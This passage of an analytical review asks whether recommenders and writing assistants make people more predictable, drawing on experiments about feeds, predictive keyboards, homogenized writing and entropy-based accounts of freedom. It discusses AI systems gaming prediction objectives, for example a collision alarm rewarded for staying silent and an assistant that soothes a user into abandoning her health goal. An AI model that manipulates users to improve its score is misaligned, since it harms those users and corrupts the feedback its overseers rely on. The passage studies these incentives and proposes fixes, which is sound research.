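Extreme content poses a different problem for Russell, because it may win clicks immediately. In *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter asks whether training would still produce a recommender that shows as much extreme political content if that content did not make people's views more predictable. The commenter guesses that it would, since such content also gets clicks in the short term. In that case, people might still become more extreme and more predictable, but the predictability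 wouldn't explain why the recommender shows them extreme content.

The commenter was replying to another participant, who had suggested that if changing people's preferences is a good way to lower the loss, it doesn't matter whether a model radicalizes them intentionally. The harm to the user is the same either way, but the remedy depends on why the recommender shows extreme content. If it shows extreme content because that gets immediate clicks, it would continue to do so even if a designer removed every reward for long-term influence.

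The two explanations predict different behavior. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender showed left-wing readers articles they were unlikely to click on because of how those articles would affect them later. An auditor could check whether a real system also gives up immediate clicks for a later effect on its users. Finding this wouldn't be conclusive, because recommenders also show unpopular items to learn about people, and the auditor would have to rule that out.

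### Users who train the algorithm

People also try to shape what the recommender does. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, had 750 people listen to songs on a music player built for the experiment. The researchers controlled the recommendations and varied only what participants believed about the algorithm. Those who read that it mainly used likes and dislikes clicked the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as often as those who read that it mainly used listening time. Participants who expected personal recommendations at the end also behaved differently from those who didn't.

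In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they did similar things on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it. Others browsed in private mode or kept separate accounts for different moods, and some wanted to avoid being "pigeonholed".

Users who steer the algorithm aren't just passively shaped by it, but steering doesn't always make them harder to predict. Someone who wants more jazz may like every jazz song and skip everything else, which gives the system a simpler pattern than her real taste would. Cen and colleagues cite theoretical work in which users exaggerate how they differ from other groups to get better recommendations. Steering also makes the evidence harder to interpret. If a user's clicks become more regular, the platform can't tell whether her taste has narrowed or she has learned to steer the feed.

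### How much of Russell's claim holds up?

Russell is right that a recommender can have an incentive to make people more predictable. The simulations show that ordinary training methods can act on an incentive to change people when the simulation's designers build one in, and the X experiment shows that a real feed can shift opinions. But Russell's stronger claim, that click-maximizing algorithms were already making people more extreme because extreme people are more predictable, goes well beyond the evidence. No field study described here shows a recommender making people more predictable in this way, or training that favored doing so, and blaming the process for a resurgence of fascism is speculation.

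The evidence doesn't rule out that recommenders make users more predictable either, since most of the experiments lasted between half an hour and two months. A platform could run a better experiment by randomly assigning new users to a short-horizon or a long-horizon recommender for a year, then showing both groups the same randomly chosen items for a week. If a newly trained predictor forecast the long-horizon group's choices more accurately, the longer horizon would have made people themselves more predictable. To find out whether training had selected for this, the platform would still have to work out what the recommender would have learned if its users couldn't change.

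## Do people who write and decide with AI become more alike and easier to predict?

When a writer accepts a word suggested by a writing assistant, the assistant's prediction becomes part of the text it was predicting. *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020) tested whether such suggestions make writing more predictable.

In one experiment, 109 people wrote captions for photographs on a touchscreen keyboard. Each person wrote twelve captions: four with three suggested words always showing above the keys, four with no suggestions, and four with suggestions only when the keyboard was fairly confident. The keyboard's language model didn't have the photographs as input and predicted each word from the text before it.

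The researchers counted a word as predictable if it would have been among the three suggestions before the writer typed its first letter. They applied this test to every caption, including those people wrote with the suggestions hidden. The table gives averages per caption.

| Suggestions | Predictable words | Other words | Share predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shown | 7.93 | 6.69 | 55% |
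| Shown when confident | 7.53 | 5.83 | 57% |
| Always shown | 8.31 | 5.55 | 61% |

With suggestions always showing, people used 1.14 fewer unpredictable words per caption (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.60). Some may have accepted a common word in place of a specific one, such as "man" for "hitter". Others may have skipped a word. For example, someone about to type "green tennis court" might see "tennis" suggested, tap it and leave out "green".

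The researchers had trained the keyboard on existing captions, and it didn't learn from the participants' reactions. It made their writing more predictable even though its training couldn't have rewarded it for doing so. The measure depends on the keyboard's own predictions, so it can't show whether the captions became less varied or only closer to what this keyboard predicted. A keyboard scored on accuracy would score higher either way. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos caution that commercial keyboards may not have the same kind or size of effect.

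### Alike, varied and predictable

Researchers often measure the predictability of text by its average surprise per *token*, which is a word or part of a word. They usually report this as *perplexity*, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same average surprise. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three AI systems rewrite personal narratives and measured the results with GPT-2, an older and smaller model. The originals had a perplexity of 22.8. Rewriting lowered it to 17.7 with GPT-5.4, 20.7 with Claude Sonnet and 21.8 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The largest drop is from about 4.5 to 4.1 bits of surprise per token. As with the caption measure, the text may have become less varied or only moved closer to what GPT-2 predicts.

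To measure how similar people's writing is, researchers usually convert each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then compare texts using cosine similarity, a score that is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated.

Variety within one person is the entropy of what she produces on different occasions. It can stay the same while people grow more alike. Suppose Ana describes time as a river or a thief, equally often, while Ben describes it as a wheel or a candle, also equally often. Each writer's choice of metaphor has 1 bit of entropy. Then both start using a chatbot that favors rivers and thieves, and Ben switches to those two metaphors, using them equally often, as Ana still does. Their metaphors now match half the time instead of never, but each writer's choice still has 1 bit of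 entropy.

If each writes half of the metaphors in a shared pool, then

entropy of the pool = average entropy within a writer + information about who wrote it

The last term is the information gain about the writer from seeing one metaphor. Before the chatbot, the pool's entropy was 2 bits, 1 from each term. Afterwards it is 1 bit, all from variation within each writer's own metaphors, because readers can no longer use a metaphor to infer who wrote it.

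This change makes text easier to predict for a model that has no information about the writer, halving its uncertainty, but it doesn't help a personal assistant that can already tell whether Ana or Ben is writing. On Spotify, by contrast, personalization narrowed each listener's range of podcasts but made listeners less alike. *The convergence paradox* warns against treating a loss of variety in a group as a fact about any individual's mind. Most experiments on AI-assisted writing compare texts from different people, so they are better evidence of whether writers have become more alike than of how predictable each one has become.

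### Essays, stories and metaphors

The effect of AI on a group's writing depends on what people use it for. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native English speakers to write creative metaphors. One group worked alone, a second received AI suggestions for both the metaphor and a short explanation of it, and a third came up with their own metaphors and used AI only for the explanation.

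The researchers measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same topic. Among native speakers, this similarity was 0.421 without AI and 0.457 with AI-supplied ideas. Among non-native speakers, it rose from 0.398 to 0.451, so AI ideas nearly eliminated the extra variety in their metaphors. When people using AI came up with their own metaphors, the metaphors were not significantly more alike than those written without AI. But this group's texts did become more alike when the researchers included the explanations in the comparison, because AI made the wording more uniform even though the ideas stayed varied.

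Independent raters, who didn't know which texts involved AI, rated writers who had received AI ideas as more creative. Each writer therefore has a reason to accept AI ideas, even though the group's writing ends up less varied.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them had a chatbot to use however they liked. Those who had it write much of their essay produced nearly 70% more essays that took no side. Lighter users' essays were similar to those of people without AI.

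The participants chose how heavily to use the chatbot, so part of this difference may arise because people without a strong opinion leave more of the writing to AI. More neutral essays also don't necessarily make a writer's position easier to guess. If neutral essays rose from 20% to 34%, with the rest split evenly between yes and no, the entropy of the position would rise slightly, from 1.52 to 1.58 bits.

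A second part of the study avoids self-selection. It used 86 student essays from 2021, before ChatGPT, along with expert feedback and the students' own revisions. Abdulhai and colleagues had three language models revise the same drafts using the same feedback. The models made larger changes than the students had. They also moved all the essays in much the same direction, even when told to make only minimal edits, whereas the students' revisions varied in direction.

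Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found no evidence that AI made students' essays more alike. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a technical topic and write an essay, and randomly allowed some of them to use AI. About 70% of the students allowed to use AI did so. The average similarity between essays changed by only 0.003, on a mean of 0.788, although a detector flagged much more of the AI group's text as machine-written. Similarity may have changed so little because students used the chatbot mostly to explain concepts, and less often to draft text. Essays on the same technical topic also have less room to differ than metaphors do.

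In some experiments, AI increased variety or did not reduce it. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), people thought of new uses for everyday objects after seeing examples from earlier participants, sometimes mixed with AI ideas. The AI ideas made people's own ideas more diverse but did not change their average creativity. Participants only read these ideas and did not work with a chatbot. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), writers received story plots from AI systems playing different characters, and their stories were no more alike than those of unaided writers. The study was small, but the result makes sense, because suggestions make a group's ideas more alike only if they are less varied than the ideas they replace.

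*Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* also found contrary evidence outside the laboratory, among creators who adopted text-to-image tools. After the release of Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator, adopters contributed novel ideas faster than non-adopters, and over time new ideas came from a wider range of people. However, creators chose whether to adopt the tools, and the most inventive ones may have been more likely to do so.

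### Opinions and decisions

An assistant can also change people's opinions on the subject they are writing about. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an assistant that suggested biased completions. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved toward the assistant's position. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which adds that few people realize such systems are influencing them. Like the political shift on X, this shift could make a group's opinions more or less uniform.

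A person can become easier to predict for the AI system advising her, even if her answers stay just as varied. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI system's answer, and could then change their own. They changed their answer 32.7% of the time when the AI's answer differed from theirs and 0.3% when it matched.

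Suppose a person's first answer matches the AI's 70% of the time. If she changes her mind at these rates, her final answer matches it about 80% of the time. An observer who knows what the AI recommended then faces 0.73 bits of uncertainty about her final answer, compared with 0.88 bits for her first. She might still say "sad" as often as before. The system's information includes its own advice, so the entropy of people's answers conditional on that information falls whenever advice brings their answers closer to it in this way. In this experiment the AI was biased, and working with it made people's own judgments more biased.

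### What lasts when the AI is gone

If people are predictable only while they accept an AI's suggestions, they can become less predictable by turning the AI off. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested whether people keep using a chatbot's vocabulary after a conversation with it. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that secretly favored one of two synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup", chosen at random for each participant.

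After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. Because the chatbot favored different words with different participants, the game didn't make the whole group more alike, as it would have if the chatbot had said "mug" to everyone.

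The researchers then looked for the same influence in 737,083 hours of podcasts that a classifier had identified as unscripted. In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve", a word early ChatGPT used unusually often, rose to about 44% above an estimate of what it would have been without ChatGPT, 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The share later fell to 15% below the estimate, after the word had become known as a sign of AI writing and newer models had stopped using it so often. Some other words, including "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common. The rise in "delve" made the word harder to predict, as with the hearts on Meta's chatbot.

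People may imitate chatbots no more than they imitate one another. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) analyzed real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and found that users adapted their style to the chatbot about as much as people adapt to another person, while ChatGPT adapted to its users far more. Yakura and colleagues also found that the effect in their game was about as large as in conversations between people. But a popular chatbot can pass the same favorite words to millions of people, far more than the few dozen a friend reaches.

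Longer studies differ on whether people's ideas remain more alike after they stop using AI. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), people given idea-generating strategies by a language model produced less diverse sets of ideas, both with its help and afterwards. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) followed 61 students through a week of creative tasks and a survey a month later. Those who had used ChatGPT were no longer more creative once they lost access to it, but their ideas remained more alike. Contractor and Reyes, with more than three times as many students, had everyone write a second essay without AI a week later and again found almost no difference in similarity. Their students used AI for at most 35 minutes, on a task that called for explaining facts, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

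People can also keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified images in a simulated medical diagnosis task with help from a biased AI, then made the same type of error when they worked without it. Such shared errors would make people's mistakes easier to predict for anyone who knew how the AI had been wrong.

### Narrow suggestions, anchoring and saved effort

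AI suggestions can make people more alike because the suggestions are alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8. Average similarity between the answers of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a metaphor about time, most compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

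*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that answers to the same request resemble each other even when they express different ideas. Among pairs of answers with different ideas, 20% to 32% still exceeded a similarity score of 0.8. Pairs of answers collected by Jiang and colleagues exceeded it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 answers from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of them used the river metaphor. Among answers that offered only one metaphor, the variety was equivalent to 1.86 equally common metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated, but point out that nobody had collected human answers for comparison.

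Dong and Yakura had three language models imitate the participants in their metaphor task, using details such as age, education and first language. Every simulated group was less varied than every human group, including the people who had received AI ideas. The best model reached 75.3% of the variety of unaided writers.

People's taste for familiar text may be one reason for this narrowness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters' approval combines an answer's real quality with a bonus for being typical:

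r = quality + α log π₀

where π₀ is the probability that the model gave the answer before training on human approval. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and found that raters considered the more typical answers more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model measured typicality.

When developers train a chatbot on this reward with the usual KL penalty of weight β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

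π₀^γ × exp(quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

*Verbalized Sampling* shows that a positive α makes γ greater than 1, which exaggerates the model's existing preferences among equally good answers. Suppose a model describes time as a river in 60% of its answers and as a thief in 40%, and both metaphors are equally good. If α is twice β, then γ is 3 and the split becomes 77% to 23%. The entropy of the choice falls from 0.97 to 0.78 bits.

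The typicality bonus has the same form as SMiRL's reward for familiar surroundings, but it rewards the chatbot for writing predictable text, not for making its users predictable. Users who copy the chatbot's metaphors become more predictable as a by-product. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can also produce answers that are more varied than the human data they are meant to match.

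Suggestions can also anchor people, leading them to adjust the idea in front of them instead of looking for a different one. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike than unaided ones on 19 of 28 tests. When participants edited AI drafts of short stories, they varied the wording, but the stories remained similar in much of their narrative structure and style. This fits Dong and Yakura's finding that AI reduced the variety of ideas only when it supplied the ideas.

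Accepting a suggestion also saves effort. In the caption experiment, people reported less mental and physical effort with suggestions, and the keyboard that always showed them received 206 votes as most helpful, compared with 20 for the keyboard without suggestions. But saved effort can't fully explain why the captions were predictable. The captions people had to type letter by letter were the longest, and they would have been the shortest if people had only wanted to type less.

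### Would training select for predictable writers?

Narrow output, anchoring and saved effort can all make people more alike, even when nobody has trained the system to make people predictable. The experiments, most directly the caption study, support one premise of the hazard, which is that AI can lower the entropy of what people do. They don't test whether an objective would select for this effect, because none of the researchers trained a system on how it changed the participants.

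A keyboard company could test both by randomly assigning new users to three groups for several months. One group would get no suggestions. The other two would start with the same keyboard, and the company would keep training each group's version with reinforcement learning that rewards accurate text predictions over the following weeks. One version's score would depend on what its own users wrote. The other's would depend on what similar people wrote without suggestions, so it couldn't raise its score by influencing anyone.

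At the end, the company would turn off all suggestions and have everyone write about the same new subjects for a week. It would train a fresh predictor for each person on the same amount of this writing and measure the log loss on the rest. It would use fresh predictors because a keyboard trained on its own users would probably predict their writing better, which could make them look more predictable than they are.

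If both groups with suggestions were equally predictable, and more predictable than the group without, the change would be a lasting side effect of using a keyboard that suggests words. If the users whose own writing had determined the score were the most predictable, training had probably selected for influence on what users write. The company could then check whether that keyboard had learned to suggest words that were less likely to match the user's next word but made their later writing easier to predict. It should also run a second predictor that isn't given the writer's identity, because a keyboard could make its users more alike without making any one of them less varied.

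## When is it a harm that people become more predictable?

If the keyboard company found that training had made its users' writing more predictable, it would still have to ask whether that was bad for them. People often become more predictable in ways they welcome.

### Welcome and unwelcome falls in entropy

People can become more predictable without being harmed. If a country had no rule about which side of the road to use, and each driver picked a side at random every morning, each choice would have 1 bit of entropy and half of all oncoming cars would be on a collision course. A traffic rule removes the whole bit, and drivers lose nothing they value. A pianist who practices also becomes more predictable, because she stops hitting a different wrong note each time. So does a friend who promises to come at six and does, giving up whatever else she might have done that evening.

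People's behavior also becomes more regular, possibly by the same number of bits, when they can't leave home without checking the lock twenty times, when their town loses one of its two theaters, or when they used to hear both sides of an argument and their feed now shows them only one.

The philosopher Patrick Suppes came close to treating all of these as losses of freedom. In *The nature and measurement of freedom* (1996), he proposed measuring how free an election or a market is by the entropy of people's choices. Measured by popular vote, the least free American presidential election up to 1992 was that of 1964, with 0.98 bits, and the freest were those of 1860 and 1912, with 1.87. In 1860, fifteen states allowed slavery and no woman could vote, so the measure leaves out a great deal. Suppes discussed a related objection, that if candidates campaign freely and one wins by 90% to 10%,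 the entropy is only 0.47 bits, though nobody has lost any freedom. He thought the objection had some merit, but expected that a free process would rarely produce such a lopsided result.

The measure is more convincing for markets over time. Suppose three sellers each have a third of the buyers, and only 2% of buyers switch sellers each month. The market shares have 1.58 bits of entropy, but a buyer's next choice has only 0.16 bits given last month's seller. If buyers never switched, that entropy would be zero, and Suppes points out that the sellers would then have no need to compete.

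He later applied the idea to individuals. In *Rationality, Habits and Freedom* (Suppes, 2003), he observes that we say a person with excessively regular habits isn't free to make a real choice, and that someone running a family errand will say "I am not free" when a friend suggests a movie. Most people would rather run the errand than be the man at the lock, but entropy doesn't explain why. Suppes concluded that entropy was not enough. A voter who finds that no candidate shares any of his views has no freedom in that election, however close the race.

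### Three accounts of the harm

Entropy falls in both the good cases and the bad ones, so something else must distinguish them. The bad cases might be those in which people lose options, change in ways they would not endorse, or lose bargaining power to whoever can predict them.

| What makes people more predictable | Do they lose options worth having? | Would they object? | Does it weaken their bargaining position? |
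|---|---|---|---|
| A rule about which side to drive on | No | No | No |
| A practiced skill | No | No | Rarely |
| Keeping a promise | For a while | No | Often the reverse |
| A compulsion | Not on paper | Yes | Yes, if others know of it |
| A theater closing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A feed that narrows someone's views | Not on paper | Beforehand, perhaps; afterwards, perhaps not | Possibly |

Counting options works for the theater but works badly for the traffic rule, which takes away half of a driver's options and makes the rest far more useful. It also misses the compulsion, because nothing stops the man from walking away from his door. One way around this is to count only the options that people use. *An Essay on the Mathematical Theory of Freedom*, an early attempt at a numerical measure, counts an alternative only if at least a given fraction of the population chooses it. But by that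 measure, a café whose customers all prefer tea offers no choice of drink, even with coffee on the menu.

Asking whether people would endorse the change separates the cases in the table better. The pianist wanted to play well, and the man at the lock would love to stop. But a change can also make people endorse it. Carroll and colleagues, in their paper on changing preferences, describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her does. She ends up eating badly, feeling content about it and approving of what the assistant did, though this would have horrified her when she made the original request.

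Letting a person's earlier self veto changes to her preferences would rule out too much. *Constructive Alignment* points out that schools deliberately shape children's sense of fairness, and that public health campaigns try to change what smokers want. Asking what a person would want if she knew more doesn't help either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that people's preferences can adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and that some changes leave a person no better informed and no more rational than before. Carroll and colleagues add that changing only the story in their examples, with the mathematics kept the same, can make the same influence look desirable. We therefore can't tell from the mathematics alone which changes are legitimate. It matters how the change came about, and whether the person could have found that out and resisted.

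Many critics of technology companies are concerned about bargaining power. In the Harvard Gazette's *High tech is watching you* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, says of these companies, "They know everything about us, but we know little about them." She cites a ProPublica report that breathing machines for sleep apnea were secretly sending usage data to health insurers, who could use it to justify lower payments. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Beware the Power of Prediction* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in a TED talk that predictions are often instruments of power that influence the outcomes they supposedly forecast.

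Whether being predictable harms people depends on what they are predicted to do. Suppose tea at the café costs $3 and the app could charge the woman $5. If the app can predict with certainty that she will pay, it raises the price. If there is an even chance that she will go next door instead, charging $5 would bring in only $2.50 on average, so her unpredictability keeps the price at $3. But a customer who always walks out at any price above $3 is just as predictable as one who always pays $5, and she also gets her tea for $3. A union that is certain to strike over a pay cut is in a similar position.

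This harm can also occur without anyone changing their behavior. The insurers gained their advantage by learning about patients, and the café app could do the same from its existing records. Bargaining power therefore explains why people might object to others knowing too much about them. It is relevant to lower entropy mainly because a person with very regular habits is easy for anyone to predict, even sellers with no data about her.

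### The collision alarm

Lower entropy isn't bad in itself, and neither is a shift that a system causes in its own data. Krueger and colleagues give the example of an alarm that warns drivers of an imminent collision. When the alarm works, it prompts the driver to brake and avoid the crash it predicted.

Suppose a collision alarm forecasts a 90% chance of a crash, which is correct if the driver does nothing. After a warning, the chance falls to 1%. The entropy of the outcome drops from 0.47 bits to 0.08, and everyone is better off. But if the developers score the original forecast with log loss, its average loss is 3.29 bits when the alarm warns the driver and only 0.47 bits when it stays silent, so an alarm trained to minimize that loss would do better by not warning anyone.

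Krueger and colleagues judge such shifts by whether they serve the system's purpose. The alarm exists to prevent collisions, and its warnings do that. A news recommender is supposed to predict its readers' existing interests, so Krueger and colleagues regard gaining accuracy by changing those interests as a form of cheating. The test is useful, but it depends on someone choosing a good purpose. If a company decided that its recommender's purpose was to create loyal customers, the same change in readers would pass the test.

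### The case for a general hazard

A reward for predictability could still be a general hazard if it tends to produce the unwelcome changes along with the welcome ones. One reason to think it does is that nobody has to intend the unwelcome ones. In *Re-engineering Humanity*, Solove interviews the philosopher Evan Selinger, who says technology companies make people more predictable by making them more programmable. His example is the "I agree" button. Its designers wanted transactions to take as little effort as possible, and Selinger doesn't accuse them of trying to oppress anyone, but he fears that this design trains people to respond automatically when they ought to stop and think.

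*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, a summary of a research paper, argues that an AI system could deplete a person's agency even if it understood their values perfectly and sought no power of its own. In its simulation, a person chooses repeatedly among four actions that are equally good in the long run. The value of each action drifts at random, and the AI system slightly raises the value of whichever action it recommends. Each increase is only 1/200 as large as the random changes, but after 10,000 steps the person is left with a single action. Their choices then have almost no entropy, compared with 2 bits if they chose all four actions equally often.

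Such a small nudge can matter because nudges in the same direction add up, while random changes largely cancel out. After ten thousand random steps of size 1, a value is typically about 100 units from where it started. If every nudge favored the same action, together they would shift the value by 50 units.

The person in the simulation also earns much more reward than without the AI system, so a developer who looked only at reward would consider the system a success. Freezing the AI system's picture of the person's original values gave similar results. But the researchers wrote the rule by which a recommendation makes an action more valuable, and they didn't test it on people. The simulation shows that, under that rule, weak, persistent influence can narrow someone's choices.

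In the discussion below the summary, a commenter objects that people value having good options, so an AI system that learned human values would learn to preserve them. The reply is that human values are flexible, and that a system that weighs agency against everything else will gradually trade agency away. This reply is a serious one if the system can also affect how much people care about having options. Otherwise, the commenter seems right.

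Another concern is that ordinary measures of accuracy, which developers use almost everywhere, reward making people more predictable. Marichal (2025), in *You Must Become an Algorithmic Problem*, describes two possible reasons why a model predicts people badly. If it has too little data, the company can collect more. If people are too variable, the only way left to improve the predictions is to make people behave more as the model expects. Zuboff believes that companies already do this, because competition for better predictions led them from monitoring behavior to intervening in it. In a piece published by Nesta, she writes that "the goal now is to automate us." Her account of the incentive fits the mathematics of scoring rules, but she attributes more deliberate control to companies than the field experiments on feeds have shown.

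Harm often occurs without anyone intending it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people largely because they need people's work and cooperation, and that people could lose this influence as AI replaces them, even if each AI system did what its designers intended. This could happen without people becoming more predictable, but predictability and the loss of influence could reinforce each other, since workers who are easy to replace and customers who never leave are both easy to ignore.

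The most persuasive argument is that changing what people want can undermine alignment methods, which learn what people want from their choices, ratings and corrections. Ten aisle bookings in a row would normally be good evidence that a traveler likes aisle seats. If her assistant would have talked any traveler into the aisle, developers can't learn from those bookings what she wanted before. Complaints help developers fix most faults in a product, but a system that changes what people want can make the complaints stop, as Alice's assistant did.

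The way we gather evidence about people's preferences always affects that evidence. *Constructive Alignment* cites the finding that people favor a medical treatment more when doctors describe it by its survival rate than by its death rate, although the two descriptions are equivalent. The problem is worse when training rewards a system for influencing people's answers.

### Objections and replies

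One objection is that entropy is only a proxy for what matters. If the harm lies in manipulation, lost options or exploitation, researchers should study those directly, because measuring entropy will also raise false alarms about harmless sources of predictability, such as traffic rules and piano lessons. This seems correct about harm, but the concern about incentives remains, because training still rewards lower entropy even if entropy isn't what matters. An unexplained fall in entropy is also a reasonable prompt to look for the cause, though it doesn't prove harm.

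Improving the model is usually easier than changing people. Krueger and colleagues note that a system can have a stronger incentive to improve its score in other ways, such as predicting better, than to drive away unpredictable users. Carroll and colleagues, in their work on manipulation, likewise say that a system with little effect on people will probably have no incentive to change them, while one that can influence them easily often will have one.

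The balance can shift, however. Even when the café app's forecast of tea was 20 points too low, the error accounted for only about a quarter of its loss. Once the app has corrected that error, it can reduce its loss further only by finding new information about the woman or making her more regular. As models improve and useful new data become scarce, entropy makes up more of the remaining loss. Assistants that talk with people all day may also make influence easier.

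Companies don't always want predictable customers. Spotify, for example, may keep more subscribers if their listening is varied. The hazard is therefore limited to objectives that reward predictability more than novelty. It makes sense to examine each system separately, since the two effects won't necessarily cancel out.

Predictable people might also be happier. In *Algorithm and Blues*, Frischmann imagines smart technology giving us a world with no traffic congestion, no surprise illnesses and eventually "no surprises of any kind." Most of us would welcome the first two. Marichal thinks people let algorithms choose for them partly because it relieves an "anxiety of choice."

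Frischmann and Selinger, in *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, imagine an extreme case in which a worldwide system of sensors and automation makes everyone as happy as possible at the lowest cost. They suggest the cheapest method might be to shape people's tastes and expectations until very little satisfies them. They think few people would agree to build it, because everyone would then live a life that someone else had determined. The philosopher Peter Singer told them that he might accept it. He said that if it really achieved the greatest happiness for all sentient beings forever, that would be worth more than democracy. Someone who agrees with Singer has no objection to predictability as such, but still has a reason to worry that people's happiness would be hard to verify, because the system shapes their reports of it.

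The most fundamental objection to equating entropy with autonomy is that randomness can raise entropy without giving anyone more control. A woman who lets a coin choose her drink has a full bit of entropy but no more control over her life than before. *The Application of Entropy to the Measurement of Social and Economic Freedom*, an early proposal for an entropy measure, remarks that unpredictability often passes "under the sacred name of liberty." Being predictable doesn't stop you from deciding, either, since a friend who can forecast your answer hasn't made the decision for you. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) distinguishes the question of whether you will lose from the question of whether to lose, which you settle by forming an intention. On AskPhilosophers (2013), Jonathan Westphal points out that we can use statistics to predict correctly how many people will die on railway lines in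 a year, even though each person who crosses the track does so freely.

More entropy in people's behavior doesn't necessarily mean more freedom, but a model can mistake a considered change of mind for noise. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses people whose moral judgments shift while they are giving feedback to an AI system. Some may be working out what they think, in which case their later answers deserve more weight. Others may be answering inconsistently, in which case training should discount the variation. Developers need to know why the answers changed to choose the right remedy. A prediction loss doesn't include that information, so a system could improve its score as much by keeping someone from reconsidering her views as by helping her stop making typing errors.

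## Which changes to training remove the reward, and what do they cost?

Developers have to change how they train a system if they want it to help someone avoid typing errors without discouraging her from changing her mind. The most direct changes ensure that a forecast's influence on her behavior can't increase the system's reward.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody saw

Suppose the café app makes a forecast for every visit but hides it on one visit in twenty, chosen at random, and the developers compute its loss only on the visits where it is hidden. The woman orders tea half the time when she sees no forecast, and a forecast influences her as strongly as in the earlier example.

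| Forecast of tea | Loss if she sees it (bits) | Loss if she doesn't (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.89 | 1.21 |
| 90% | 0.72 | 1.74 |
| 96% | 0.66 | 2.35 |

The app does best by exaggerating when she sees the forecast, but when she doesn't, the ordinary theory of proper scoring rules applies again and 50% is the best answer. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed this kind of scoring for *oracles*, AI systems that only answer questions, in a paper that Chan names as the closest work to his own.

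The app learns more slowly, since it needs twenty times as many visits to get the same amount of feedback. It also learns to predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, rather than what will happen when people do. In Chan's election example, a forecaster trained this way would publish 80%, which would be eleven points too high because the announcement itself lowers the candidate's chance.

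Hiding forecasts can also be dangerous. It would remove the collision alarm's incentive to stay silent, but only if the developers sometimes withheld a warning from a driver who was about to crash. They would have to collect data on withheld warnings in a simulator or on a test track.

Hiding today's forecast doesn't undo the effect of the forecasts a customer saw last month. If those gave her a tea habit, she will also be easier to predict on visits when the forecast is hidden, so training that counts rewards over many months could favor creating the habit. Scoring the app only on customers who have never used it would fix this, as long as they resemble the customers who do.

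Chan suggests combining the audit penalty with flat pay instead of an ordinary scoring rule. The forecaster can then affect only the penalty, so it does best by reporting honestly. Chan is unsure how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm, but adding one to a training objective is easy. The harder problem is that an auditor who knows the original probability hardly needs the forecast.

### Forecasts that depend on the response

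Forecasters can also predict what will happen under each response people might make. Climate scientists already do this when they project temperatures for several levels of emissions. Boeken and colleagues show that this approach solves the problem in their Covid-19 example, where no single forecast could be right. The forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever policy makers do.

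This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response, and if nothing else affects both. Boeken and colleagues prove that when we know just the causal diagram, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only under a condition like this.

Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may not give it. The score still includes the entropy term, so the forecaster can raise its score by misreporting one response to steer people toward a more predictable one, as in the earlier example of the client with two actions. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general.

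They propose removing the entropy term and scoring only the gap between the forecast and what happens. Nobody observes the gap directly, but repeated observations provide an estimate. If the app announces the same forecast f on n visits and the woman orders tea on a fraction m of them, then for the Brier score

estimated gap = (m − f)² − m(1 − m) / (n − 1)

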